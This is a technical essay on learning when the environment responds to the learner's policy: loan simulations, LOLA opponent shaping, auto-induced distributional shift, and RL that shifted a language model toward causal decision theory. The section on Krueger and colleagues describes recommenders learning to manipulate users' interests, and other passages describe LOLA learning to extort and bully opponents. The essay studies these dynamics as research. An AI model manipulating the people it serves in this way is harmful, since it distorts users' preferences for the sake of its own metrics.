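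In the main comparison for the objective that penalises the wealth gap, PePG earned a profit of 4.91 million with a gap of 47. PePG used a fixed weight on fairness in that run, while REINFORCE adjusted its weight as it learned. When both adjusted the weight, PePG earned 1.30 million with a gap of 72, and REINFORCE earned 0.37 million with a gap of 745.

The simulation doesn't isolate the response term's contribution to PePG's advantage. The simulated population responds to the loans that the bank actually approves. Those approvals are actions in the bank's record, and the returns that REINFORCE assigns to them include the later applications and wealth they lead to within the episode. REINFORCE's expected update therefore already includes the response, as it does with the absent-minded driver. The bank cannot observe how likely each person is to apply, which is one reason Palit and colleagues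 argue that the problem isn't an ordinary decision process, but this hidden information doesn't remove anything from that update.

The two learners differed in other ways that probably matter more. REINFORCE gave all applicants who arrived together the same credit, based on the group's total reward, so it reinforced a good loan and a bad one equally if the bank approved them together. PePG ran a simplified, differentiable copy of the whole population and could calculate how each approval probability affected expected profit. PePG also trained in the responsive environment before deployment, whereas REINFORCE trained in one that reset wealth and application histories after every episode.

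A fixed rule that was given each applicant's risk of default and approved only profitable loans earned 8.96 million, more than either learner. It did not account for how the population would respond, so most of the profit that REINFORCE missed could have come from choosing safer borrowers. A fairer test would give REINFORCE the same individual credit and training environment as the other learner, or make applicants respond to the bank's announced policy before the bank approves anyone.

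### A model or more deployments

PePG needs only one deployment per update and a modest amount of computation. In the gridworld, a round took 11.7 seconds, compared with 13.0 for repeated retraining and 24.3 for the mixed method. Its main drawback is that it relies on a model of the environment's response. If the modelled response has the wrong sign, the learner moves away from the optimum, and the developer can't detect the error from the current policy's trajectories. The developer can check the model by deploying a slightly different policy, waiting for the environment to respond, and comparing the change in return with the prediction.

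Chen and Huang's method needs no model, but it needs a great many such trials. Their test used 1,000 directions in each of 401 rounds, or about 802,000 policy evaluations. A platform that can replace its policy forty times a year would need about 20,000 years to run that many. The policies in their test vary in only 15 independent directions, so thirty evaluations per round would have covered them all. The total would then have been about 12,000 evaluations, which the same platform could run in about 300 years.

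These figures also assume that each evaluation is exact, as it was in the test. With sampled returns, the finite-difference learner that needed about a thousand episodes per policy in the Newcomb bandit would need about 500 million at the distance Chen and Huang used, δ = 10⁻⁴. A larger δ reduces this number but makes the slope estimate less accurate when the return is curved. Each deployment must also last until the environment has responded.

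A partial model can make most of these deployments unnecessary. In the loan example, the population responds only to the approval rate, through f. The bank can calculate from its own records how each parameter of its policy affects the approval rate, and how a shift in scores would affect its profit. It cannot calculate the slope of f, but it can estimate it by using two thresholds in turn and waiting for scores to settle under each. This works even if the approval rule has thousands of parameters. But if approvals also changed the spread of scores, or made people with a given score less likely to repay, the bank's estimate would leave out that part of the response.

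## Opponents that learn and populations that are selected

An opponent that is a learning program responds to the agent's policy by training on the games they play. The response develops over the course of learning, because the opponent's play changes only when the opponent updates. REINFORCE does not account for this response, just as it did not account for the predictor's.

### Differentiating through the opponent's next step

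In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) calculate the missing term and add it. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the two players' returns when their policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. Player 1's update under their method, LOLA, follows from three steps.

1. Assume that player 2 is a *naive learner*, which treats player 1 as fixed and is about to take an ordinary gradient step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. Here ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ₂, and η is player 2's assumed learning rate.
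2. Aim for the return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is about V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.
3. Take the slope with respect to θ₁, bearing in mind that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁:

LOLA gradient = ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

The first part is the direct term. The second is a response term, which multiplies the effect of player 1's policy on player 2's next step by the effect of that step on player 1's return. (Step 3 also produces a third term, because ∇₂V₁ depends on θ₁ too. Foerster and colleagues drop it.)

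They test the method on the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting therefore always earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the game is played once, LOLA's response term is zero, because nothing player 1 does changes player 2's incentive to defect. (An exact copy is different, since its policy changes together with the agent's.)

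In the repeated game, a policy can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 has cooperated and with probability b after it has defected, while player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. The average payoffs per round are then

V₁ = −2 + 2q − b − (a − b)q

V₂ = −2 − q + 2b + 2(a − b)q

The direct term is −q for a and −(1 − q) for b, so a naive player 1 lowers both and ends up always defecting. But the slope of V₂ in q is 2(a − b) − 1, so player 2 learns to cooperate if a exceeds b by more than ½. The response term is 2η(2 − a + b) for a and the negative of that for b. It pushes player 1 towards a = 1 and b = 0, which is *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Near tit-for-tat, the response term for a outweighs the direct term only if η > q/2. This fits the results in *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues,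 2022), which found that LOLA and its relatives all learned to defect when the assumed learning rate was low.

### Results compared with naive learning

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind of learner, with policies that depended on both players' last moves. They also tested matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time, and naive learners tend to cycle around it, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

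| Pair of learners | Dilemma: reward per round | Dilemma: tit-for-tat play | Pennies: equilibrium play | Pennies: standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | −1.98 | 20.0% | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | −1.17 | 66.4% | 93.2% | 0.06 |

Foerster and colleagues suggest that LOLA converges in matching pennies because each agent anticipates that exploiting an opponent who favors one side of the coin will leave the agent itself easier to exploit after the opponent's next update.

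When a LOLA learner played the dilemma against a naive learner, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, which earned −1.99 each. In matching pennies, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports only a slight advantage for LOLA over a naive learner, 0.02 against −0.02.

### Where LOLA goes wrong

LOLA uses the gradient of the opponent's return, so it needs the opponent's parameters and rewards. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from the opponent's moves in the Coin Game. In this game, a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is the other player's colour. When LOLA learners knew each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When they estimated the parameters, this fell to about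 60%, not far above the share for naive learners, which picked up coins regardless of colour.

The method is also inconsistent when both players use it, since each assumes that the other is naive. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show the consequences with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. They push with forces x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners that start with equal forces settle at ½ each, with a loss of 0. At that point, a LOLA rider calculates that pushing harder will make the other ease off. Both riders make this calculation, and neither eases off. With a learning rate of 0.1, they end up at x + y = 4/3 and a loss of 4/9 each. (This version of LOLA keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped.)

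An obvious fix is to assume that the opponent uses LOLA too, then that it assumes the same of its own opponent, and so on. Willi and colleagues prove that this can diverge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the n-th level gives a step of 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y), which grows without limit. They instead trained neural networks to produce a pair of updates, each based on a correct prediction of the other. These updates converged at higher learning rates than LOLA's did, but Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent updates can still push players away from stable outcomes like x + y = 1. Inconsistency therefore can't fully explain LOLA's behaviour on the tandem.

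LOLA can also learn to bully its opponent, as in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, the one who goes straight gains 1 at the other's expense. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA scored 0.94 against a naive learner, which scored −0.97, but −85.96 against another LOLA learner. Willi and colleagues report that LOLA without the approximation in step 2 learns to swerve when it assumes a high learning rate for its opponent. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), the LOLA learner that assumed the higher learning rate for its opponent mostly went straight and got the other to swerve.

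### Putting the opponent's learning inside the episode

According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), most later methods either differentiate through the opponent's update, as LOLA does, or lengthen the episode to include several of those updates. Lengthening the episode makes the opponent's learning a delayed consequence of the agent's actions, so the direct term already includes it.

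An opponent usually learns from a batch of B games, so a single action shifts its update by only about 1/B, but the update then affects all B games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) therefore credit each action with the remaining reward in its own game plus the later rewards in all B games. Their estimator is unbiased and needs neither second derivatives nor the opponent's parameters. Earlier rules for assigning credit gave too much weight to the current game, and agents trained with them on the same task defected.

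Agents trained with this estimator learned *extortion* against naive learners, making cooperation the opponent's best reply while keeping most of the gains for themselves. They cooperated with one another only if their training pool also included naive learners. Without naive learners, no agent could observe another learning, and all defected.

Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain LOLA's successes. If LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, its simulated opponent stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape its opponent and is hard to exploit. If LOLA looks 20 steps ahead, its simulated opponent has had time to give in. Both players then try to extort each other, and both receive little reward.

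Weis and colleagues did not use a separate opponent-learning process. They trained sequence models on 100-round dilemmas, half the time against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, with no information about which they faced. To do well, the models had to infer their opponent's strategy and adapt to it during the episode. This adaptation made them open to extortion, and when two of them tried to extort each other, both learned to cooperate. A standard policy-gradient method was enough because the opponent adapted within the episode. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or gave the models their opponent's identity, the models learned to defect.

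For large language models, LOLA is impractical because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out. They use a shortcut from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, who assume that the opponent prefers actions with higher values. Let A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than expected each round's actions turned out for the agent and for the opponent. The agent's action in round t then receives the credit

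A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

where β sets the strength of the correction. If the agent has done well so far, this favours actions that help the opponent. If it has done badly, it favours actions that hurt the opponent. The result is a form of reciprocity.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues' models earned 2.96 per round with the correction, close to the payoff for full cooperation. Without it, they earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. In a negotiation game, a new model was trained to exploit an already trained one, but learned to cooperate with it instead. The method isn't reliable, since two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. It also needs the opponent's rewards during training, but not afterwards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) had earlier shown that one language model can influence another's learning through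 interaction alone.

### A dilemma with one's own next step

A policy can also affect the learner's own future rewards in ways that its update ignores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test for this in which the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
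| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The agent doesn't observe its previous action, and its discount factor is zero, so its updates should depend only on the present reward. Krueger and colleagues wanted the agent to defect and counted cooperation as a failure.

Multiplying these rewards by ten and adding ten gives 5, 0, 15 and 10, the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit, with the previous action serving as the prediction. If the agent cooperates with probability p at this step and p′ at the previous one, its expected reward is p′ − ½p − ½, so the direct term is −½ and the response term is +1.

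REINFORCE follows the direct term and, as expected, almost never learned to cooperate. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and in longer runs it was still doing so after 50,000 steps. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly records cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −½. These records can keep the Q-values for cooperating and defecting about equal, and both were near −0.07 in the runs that cooperated. The effect depended on a hard-coded cooperative first state and one artificial memory of a defection that was rewarded with −½. Without such a start, Q-learning always came to defect.

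### What selection adds

*Population-based training* is a common way to tune settings such as learning rates during training. It runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it ranks them by performance, replaces the policy parameters and settings of the worst 20% with those of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the settings.

Krueger and colleagues applied this to populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 REINFORCE learners, ranking them by their reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often came to cooperate, even though each learner's own update still didn't account for the future. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give selection more chances to copy it before REINFORCE makes it defect.

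Selection accounts for the environment's response because it compares learners whose rewards each include the response to their own policy. If p changes slowly, p′ is about equal to p, and the average reward is ½p − ½. A learner with p = 0.9 then averages −0.05 and one with p = 0.1 averages −0.45, so the cooperative learner is more likely to be copied. Within each learner, however, REINFORCE compares the two actions after the same past, where defection always yields ½ more reward.

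Cooperation appeared even with T = 1, when selection is based on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector earns ½, and selection copies it over a cooperator. At the next step the new defector earns ½, but the original one earns −½ and is overwritten by its own copy. Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle then repeats, which would keep defection from taking over. By their reward table, however, both defectors now earn −½ while the cooperators earn 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors with cooperators.

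They also replaced selection with a second REINFORCE process that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. A horizon longer than one step is therefore enough to make training account for the environment's response to the policy, while the result at T = 1 depends on the link between a learner's current policy and its previous action.

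### Swapping learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the formula p′ − ½p − ½, p′ now comes from another learner, so cooperating only lowers a learner's own reward. The manufacturer's trial of driving styles had the same property by accident.

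Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of REINFORCE alone, although ten learners with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time.

Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, where a recommender predicts which news articles users will click. Showing users an article increases their interest in similar ones, and users who see little that interests them visit less often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by changing its audience. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, and swapping did not noticeably reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the audiences become increasingly different, so the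 best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

### Modelling the response or measuring it

LOLA computes the response term from a model of how the opponent learns, so it can use the term before the opponent has reacted. If the model is wrong, as it is when two LOLA learners play each other, the term can make both players worse off. Selection needs no such model and can account for responses that nobody anticipated. But it needs many learners with separate environments, and each environment has to respond before the learners are compared. Selection resembles estimating a slope by deploying nearby policies, except that it copies the better learners instead of calculating a direction.

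Selection can also be used to find agents that do well against opponents that learn, the problem LOLA addresses. Lu and colleagues trained agents to choose a new policy after each of their opponent's updates, and judged them by their total reward over 100 updates. They used either PPO, a policy-gradient method, or a genetic algorithm, which selects among whole agents. Against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, the PPO agent earned −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, close to the payoffs for mutual cooperation. The genetic algorithm found an agent that earned −0.73 while LOLA earned −2.09, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. Against a naive learner, however, PPO did better, earning −0.51 while the genetic algorithm earned about −0.75.

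Whether a learner should take into account how its environment responds to it depends on the learner's purpose. Foerster and colleagues want cooperation to emerge, while Krueger and colleagues treat it as a warning sign, because the same process could lead a recommender to manipulate its users. They note that a collision-warning system is supposed to change its own data by preventing crashes, but a news recommender is supposed to predict its readers without making them more predictable. Omitting the response term from the recommender's update therefore helps guard against manipulation. A team that adds population-based training only to tune the learning rate may remove that safeguard without changing the loss function.

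## A language model trained in prisoner's dilemmas against itself

If a language model plays a game against a copy of itself, the copy always responds to the model's policy, because it has the same policy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, an August 2026 research note, describes training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Kimi learned to defect, and afterwards it was also more likely to favour causal decision theory when asked for its views.

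In the basic game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its copy's by 2. Subtracting 5 from the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit and dividing by 5 gives the same numbers, with the copy's cooperation corresponding to the full box.

### The training procedure

The experimenters wrote 32 prompts that present the game in different settings. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their prices or cut them. In another, Kimi writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. Every prompt states that the other player is the same model with the same weights and prompt. None contains words like "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

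Each training step had four parts.

1. Kimi answered each prompt 16 times.
2. The experimenters graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 answers to the same prompt.
3. They subtracted the average grade of the 16 answers. The remainder is the answer's *advantage*.
4. They made answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

This method is Dr. GRPO, a variant of group relative policy optimization, which is a common policy-gradient method for language models. It resembles REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. The updates changed only a rank-32 adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers.

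Each update applies to the whole answer, including the reasoning that precedes the choice. If answers ending in defection usually contain causal arguments, training that makes defection more probable also makes those arguments more probable.

### Why Kimi learned to defect

Let c be the probability that Kimi cooperates and c′ the probability that its copy does. Kimi's expected payoff is

V(c, c′) = c[c′ − (1 − c′)] + (1 − c) × 2c′ = 2c′ − c

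The direct term is −1 and the response term is +2, so the total gradient is +1. When c′ = c, the policy has value c, so full cooperation is optimal, but full defection is the only stable policy.

The grading supplies only the direct term. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defecting answer meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so its grade is 16/15, or about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, which gives cooperating answers an advantage of about −0.57 and defecting answers about +0.57. The gap between the two grades is 17/15 however many answers cooperate, so training on any group that contains both kinds reinforces defection.

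Subtracting the average grade hardly matters here, as in the Newcomb bandit, though some readers of the note blamed it, arguing that a model rewarded for beating its peers will naturally defect against them. The expected push on c is −1 without the subtraction and −17/16 with it, because a cooperating answer slightly raises the average that the experimenters subtract from its own grade.

The direct term depends on which payoffs the reward includes. If each answer's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, it averages (2c′ − c) + (2c − c′) = c + c′, and its direct term is +1. In any symmetric game, adding the other player's payoff to the reward makes the direct term equal to the total gradient, because the effect of one player's choice on the other's payoff equals the response term. This has the same effect as crediting the copy's decision as one's own, as the absent-minded driver's records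 did.

If every answer receives the average payoff of its own group, all the advantages are zero, because step 3 subtracts that same average from every answer's reward. This reward therefore doesn't encourage cooperation, even though groups that cooperate more earn more. The three rewards compare as follows for a group with 8 cooperators.

| Reward for each answer | Advantage if it cooperates | Advantage if it defects | Expected push on c |
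|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | −0.57 | +0.57 | −17/16 |
| Sum of both players' payoffs | +0.47 | −0.47 | +7/8 |
| Its group's average payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The push in the second row is 7/8 instead of 1 because the subtracted average again depends on the answer itself. With the group average, the model would learn to cooperate if the baseline came from other groups that answered the same prompt. The signal would be noisy, since one answer changes the average of 16 by only 1/16.

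Another objection was that the training must be broken because Kimi's average reward fell. The experimenters replied that the algorithm improves the policy against a fixed opponent. By that standard it succeeded, because always defecting earns 2c against a copy of the original model that cooperates at rate c, while the original policy earns c.

### The prompts with a larger temptation

Half of the 32 prompts pay 10 instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. The expected payoff is then

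V(c, c′) = 10c′ − c − 8cc′

The direct term is −1 − 8c, which is negative at every c, so training on these prompts also pushes the model toward defection. But the policy's value is 9c − 8c², so the total gradient is 9 − 16c. The best policy cooperates 9/16 of the time, about 56%, and earns 2.53, while full cooperation earns 1. A model that began by always cooperating would therefore earn more at first as it learned to defect, and its return would not drop below 1 until c fell below ⅛. A decline in cooperation on these prompts is therefore not always a failure to account for the copy.

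### What each decision theory recommends

Before training, Kimi's reasoning often appealed to *superrationality*, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that identical reasoners in the same situation should expect to make the same choice. This resembles the evidential argument for cooperating, but that argument depends on how much the agent knows about its own policy.

An evidential agent that knows c exactly learns nothing about its copy from its own action, so it defects. If it instead considers every value of c from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that its copy cooperates is ⅔ if it cooperates and ⅓ if it defects. In the basic game, cooperating is then worth 2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓ and defecting is worth 2 × ⅓ = ⅔, so it still defects. It cooperates only if it thinks c is probably close to 0 or close to 1. An updateless agent cooperates whatever it believes about c.

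### From choices to opinions

Kimi's reasoning about the stallholder prompt shows the change. In sample answers from steps 1 and 35, Kimi considered the argument for slashing prices but rejected it because the other stallholder would reason the same way. At step 70, it again noted that the two stallholders were identical, but concluded that both would therefore slash prices.

The experimenters then tested whether the training had affected Kimi's views on decision theory in general by asking it 1,000 times for its favourite theory. Causal decision theory came up 3.4 times as often as before training. Most of the other answers were updateless decision theory or *functional decision theory*, a closely related theory in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure.

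Their second test used DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomblike problems. 407 of them test whether a model understands such problems and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Answers to these can agree with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither.

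After training, 24 of Kimi's attitude answers had moved from evidential only to causal only, and 2 had moved the other way. One more had moved from neither to causal only. The net loss of 22 evidential-only answers was about 32% of the original number, so most of them stayed evidential only. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the understanding questions correctly, which suggests that it had not simply lost the ability to distinguish the theories.

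In this second result, only 3 of the 24 answers that became causal were to abstract questions. Of the rest, 7 were about predictors, 8 about situations with several parties, 3 about stag hunts (games where players gain by coordinating) and 3 about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. The two answers that moved the other way were also to abstract questions. The best evidence that the training changed Kimi's general views is therefore its choice of a favourite theory.

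Those views also depend on the wording of the question. When the experimenters asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 out of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered yes 0 times out of 20 both before and after. In its reasoning about the second question, Kimi usually ended up agreeing with the forum that cooperation is rational. One reader suggested that models report whichever theory they expect the user to like. That could explain some differences between prompts, but not why training changed the answers to the same question.

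The main results come from a single training run, so the very small reported p-values (about 10⁻³⁸ for the favourite theory) account for variation between answers or questions, but not between runs. An earlier run gave broadly similar results, although the experimenters changed the prompts during it. The benchmark counts use one answer per question, so some of the 24 changes may be due to chance.

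The prompts may have contributed too. Four of them state that the player's choice has no direct or causal effect on the other player's, and that the two choices need not match. This is close to the causal argument for defecting, and training on it could have made that argument more familiar. Training a second copy of Kimi on the same prompts, with the sum of both payoffs as the reward, would show how much of the shift comes from the reward.

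### How current models answer

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of DTBench's understanding questions correctly. Random guessing scores 40%. The benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish the strongest models by how well they understand decision theories, though it can still track their attitudes.

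So far, stronger models have favoured causal decision theory less. When the Kimi experimenters asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory 100 times each, both named functional decision theory every time. This seems surprising if reinforcement learning encourages causal reasoning. One of DTBench's developers took it as evidence that AI companies have not yet done much of the kind of multi-agent training that would encourage such reasoning. Another possible reason is that companies reward agents for the success of their whole team, which discourages causal reasoning, as the sum of payoffs shows.

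DTBench provides little evidence about whether a model is updateless, because it scores answers only against evidential and causal decision theory. Cooper examined 17 attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Evidential, functional and updateless reasoning lead to the same answer on 13 of these, and ordinary evidential reasoning differs from the other two on only 2. The results therefore show that Kimi moved away from one-boxing and cooperating with copies, but not why it had favored those choices before. A test would need more problems like counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent refuses to pay, to distinguish the possible reasons.

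### Cooperation with similar models without extra training

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied how existing models treat similar opponents. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for the other player's similarity to them, and collected 10 answers from each model at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. These six reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and Kimi switched abruptly.

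Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80% but never when it was 100%. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout.

In their written reasoning, the models often cited their own payoff at every similarity score and rarely cited total welfare. They made superrational arguments more often as similarity rose. Their cooperation therefore seems to come mostly from the belief that the other player will choose as they do, and Kimi's training made that belief less influential. Repeating the test on the retrained Kimi would show whether it now ignores similarity or only needs a higher score before it cooperates.

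Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium for similar players. Each player considers changing its strategy on the assumption that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stay put. For a small change in the two-player game, this amounts to

direct term + b × response term

In Kimi's basic game, the sum is −1 + 2b, so the equilibrium is cooperation when b is above ½ and defection when b is below ½. At b = 0, the players count only the direct term, as in REINFORCE. At b = 1, they are exact copies, and Kundu and colleagues prove that the equilibria are then exactly the policies that are best when both players use the same one.

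More reasoning reduces cooperation in some experiments but not in others. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to this equilibrium. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in public goods games, where each contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor. Models trained to reason at length sustained less cooperation in these games than ordinary models did. The study compared different finished models rather than one model before and after training, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Kundu and colleagues likewise found that similarity scores produced much less cooperation when there were more than two players.

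### How much this matters for real training

The Kimi experimenters say they showed only that the effect is possible, in a very simple environment that they designed to make it easy to observe. They think a company is very unlikely to train a model on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary multi-agent tasks would probably push models towards causal reasoning more weakly and noisily, but models may also do far more of them. The experimenters have no good estimate of the overall effect, and they note that deliberate training in the opposite direction might easily override it.

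A developer could at least watch for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes a decision-theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

### Ways to prevent the shift

The simplest remedy is to change the reward, as above, and another is to change how the copies choose. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, a reader pointed out that two copies with the same random draw would always take the same action. Cooperating would then earn 1 and defecting 0, so an ordinary policy gradient would teach cooperation. The reader also thought that, without a baseline, a model might learn to cooperate because it earns more in environments where its copy is more cooperative. This idea fails on average, because a bonus that is the same for both actions in an environment favours neither.

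Readers replying to the Kimi note suggested *evolution strategies*, which make small random changes to a model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that score well. If both players in a game receive the same change, a more cooperative version scores higher, and the method follows the total gradient. If they receive different changes, cooperating helps only the opponent.

The experimenters also propose mitigations that don't change the reward. One is to teach the model to choose the policy it would want all its copies to use, and then follow it. In the basic game, all 16 answers would then cooperate, so every advantage would be zero and nothing would reinforce defection. This protection lasts only while no answer defects. A single defector among 15 cooperators gets an advantage of about +1.06, while each cooperator gets −0.07, so one defection makes others more likely.

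It would not work in the prompts with the larger temptation, where the best shared policy itself defects 44% of the time. The experimenters discuss a similar case, where the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 and the best policy cooperates 75% of the time. If a model followed this policy by randomizing its choices itself, training would reinforce its defections, and it would gradually cooperate less than 75% of the time. They suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers. If it always follows the number it draws, its choice after each number is certain, so training has no alternative to reinforce. But if it starts to defect sometimes after a number that calls for cooperation, training reinforces those defections.

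Another approach, known as *inoculation prompting*, is to instruct the model to reason according to causal decision theory during training only. The model might then associate its defections with the instruction and return to its earlier views once the instruction is removed. The risk is that the instruction produces more defections for training to reinforce, and that the model keeps defecting without it. The experimenters propose testing such defences in a contest where one team builds more realistic training that induces causal reasoning and another tries to prevent that reasoning.
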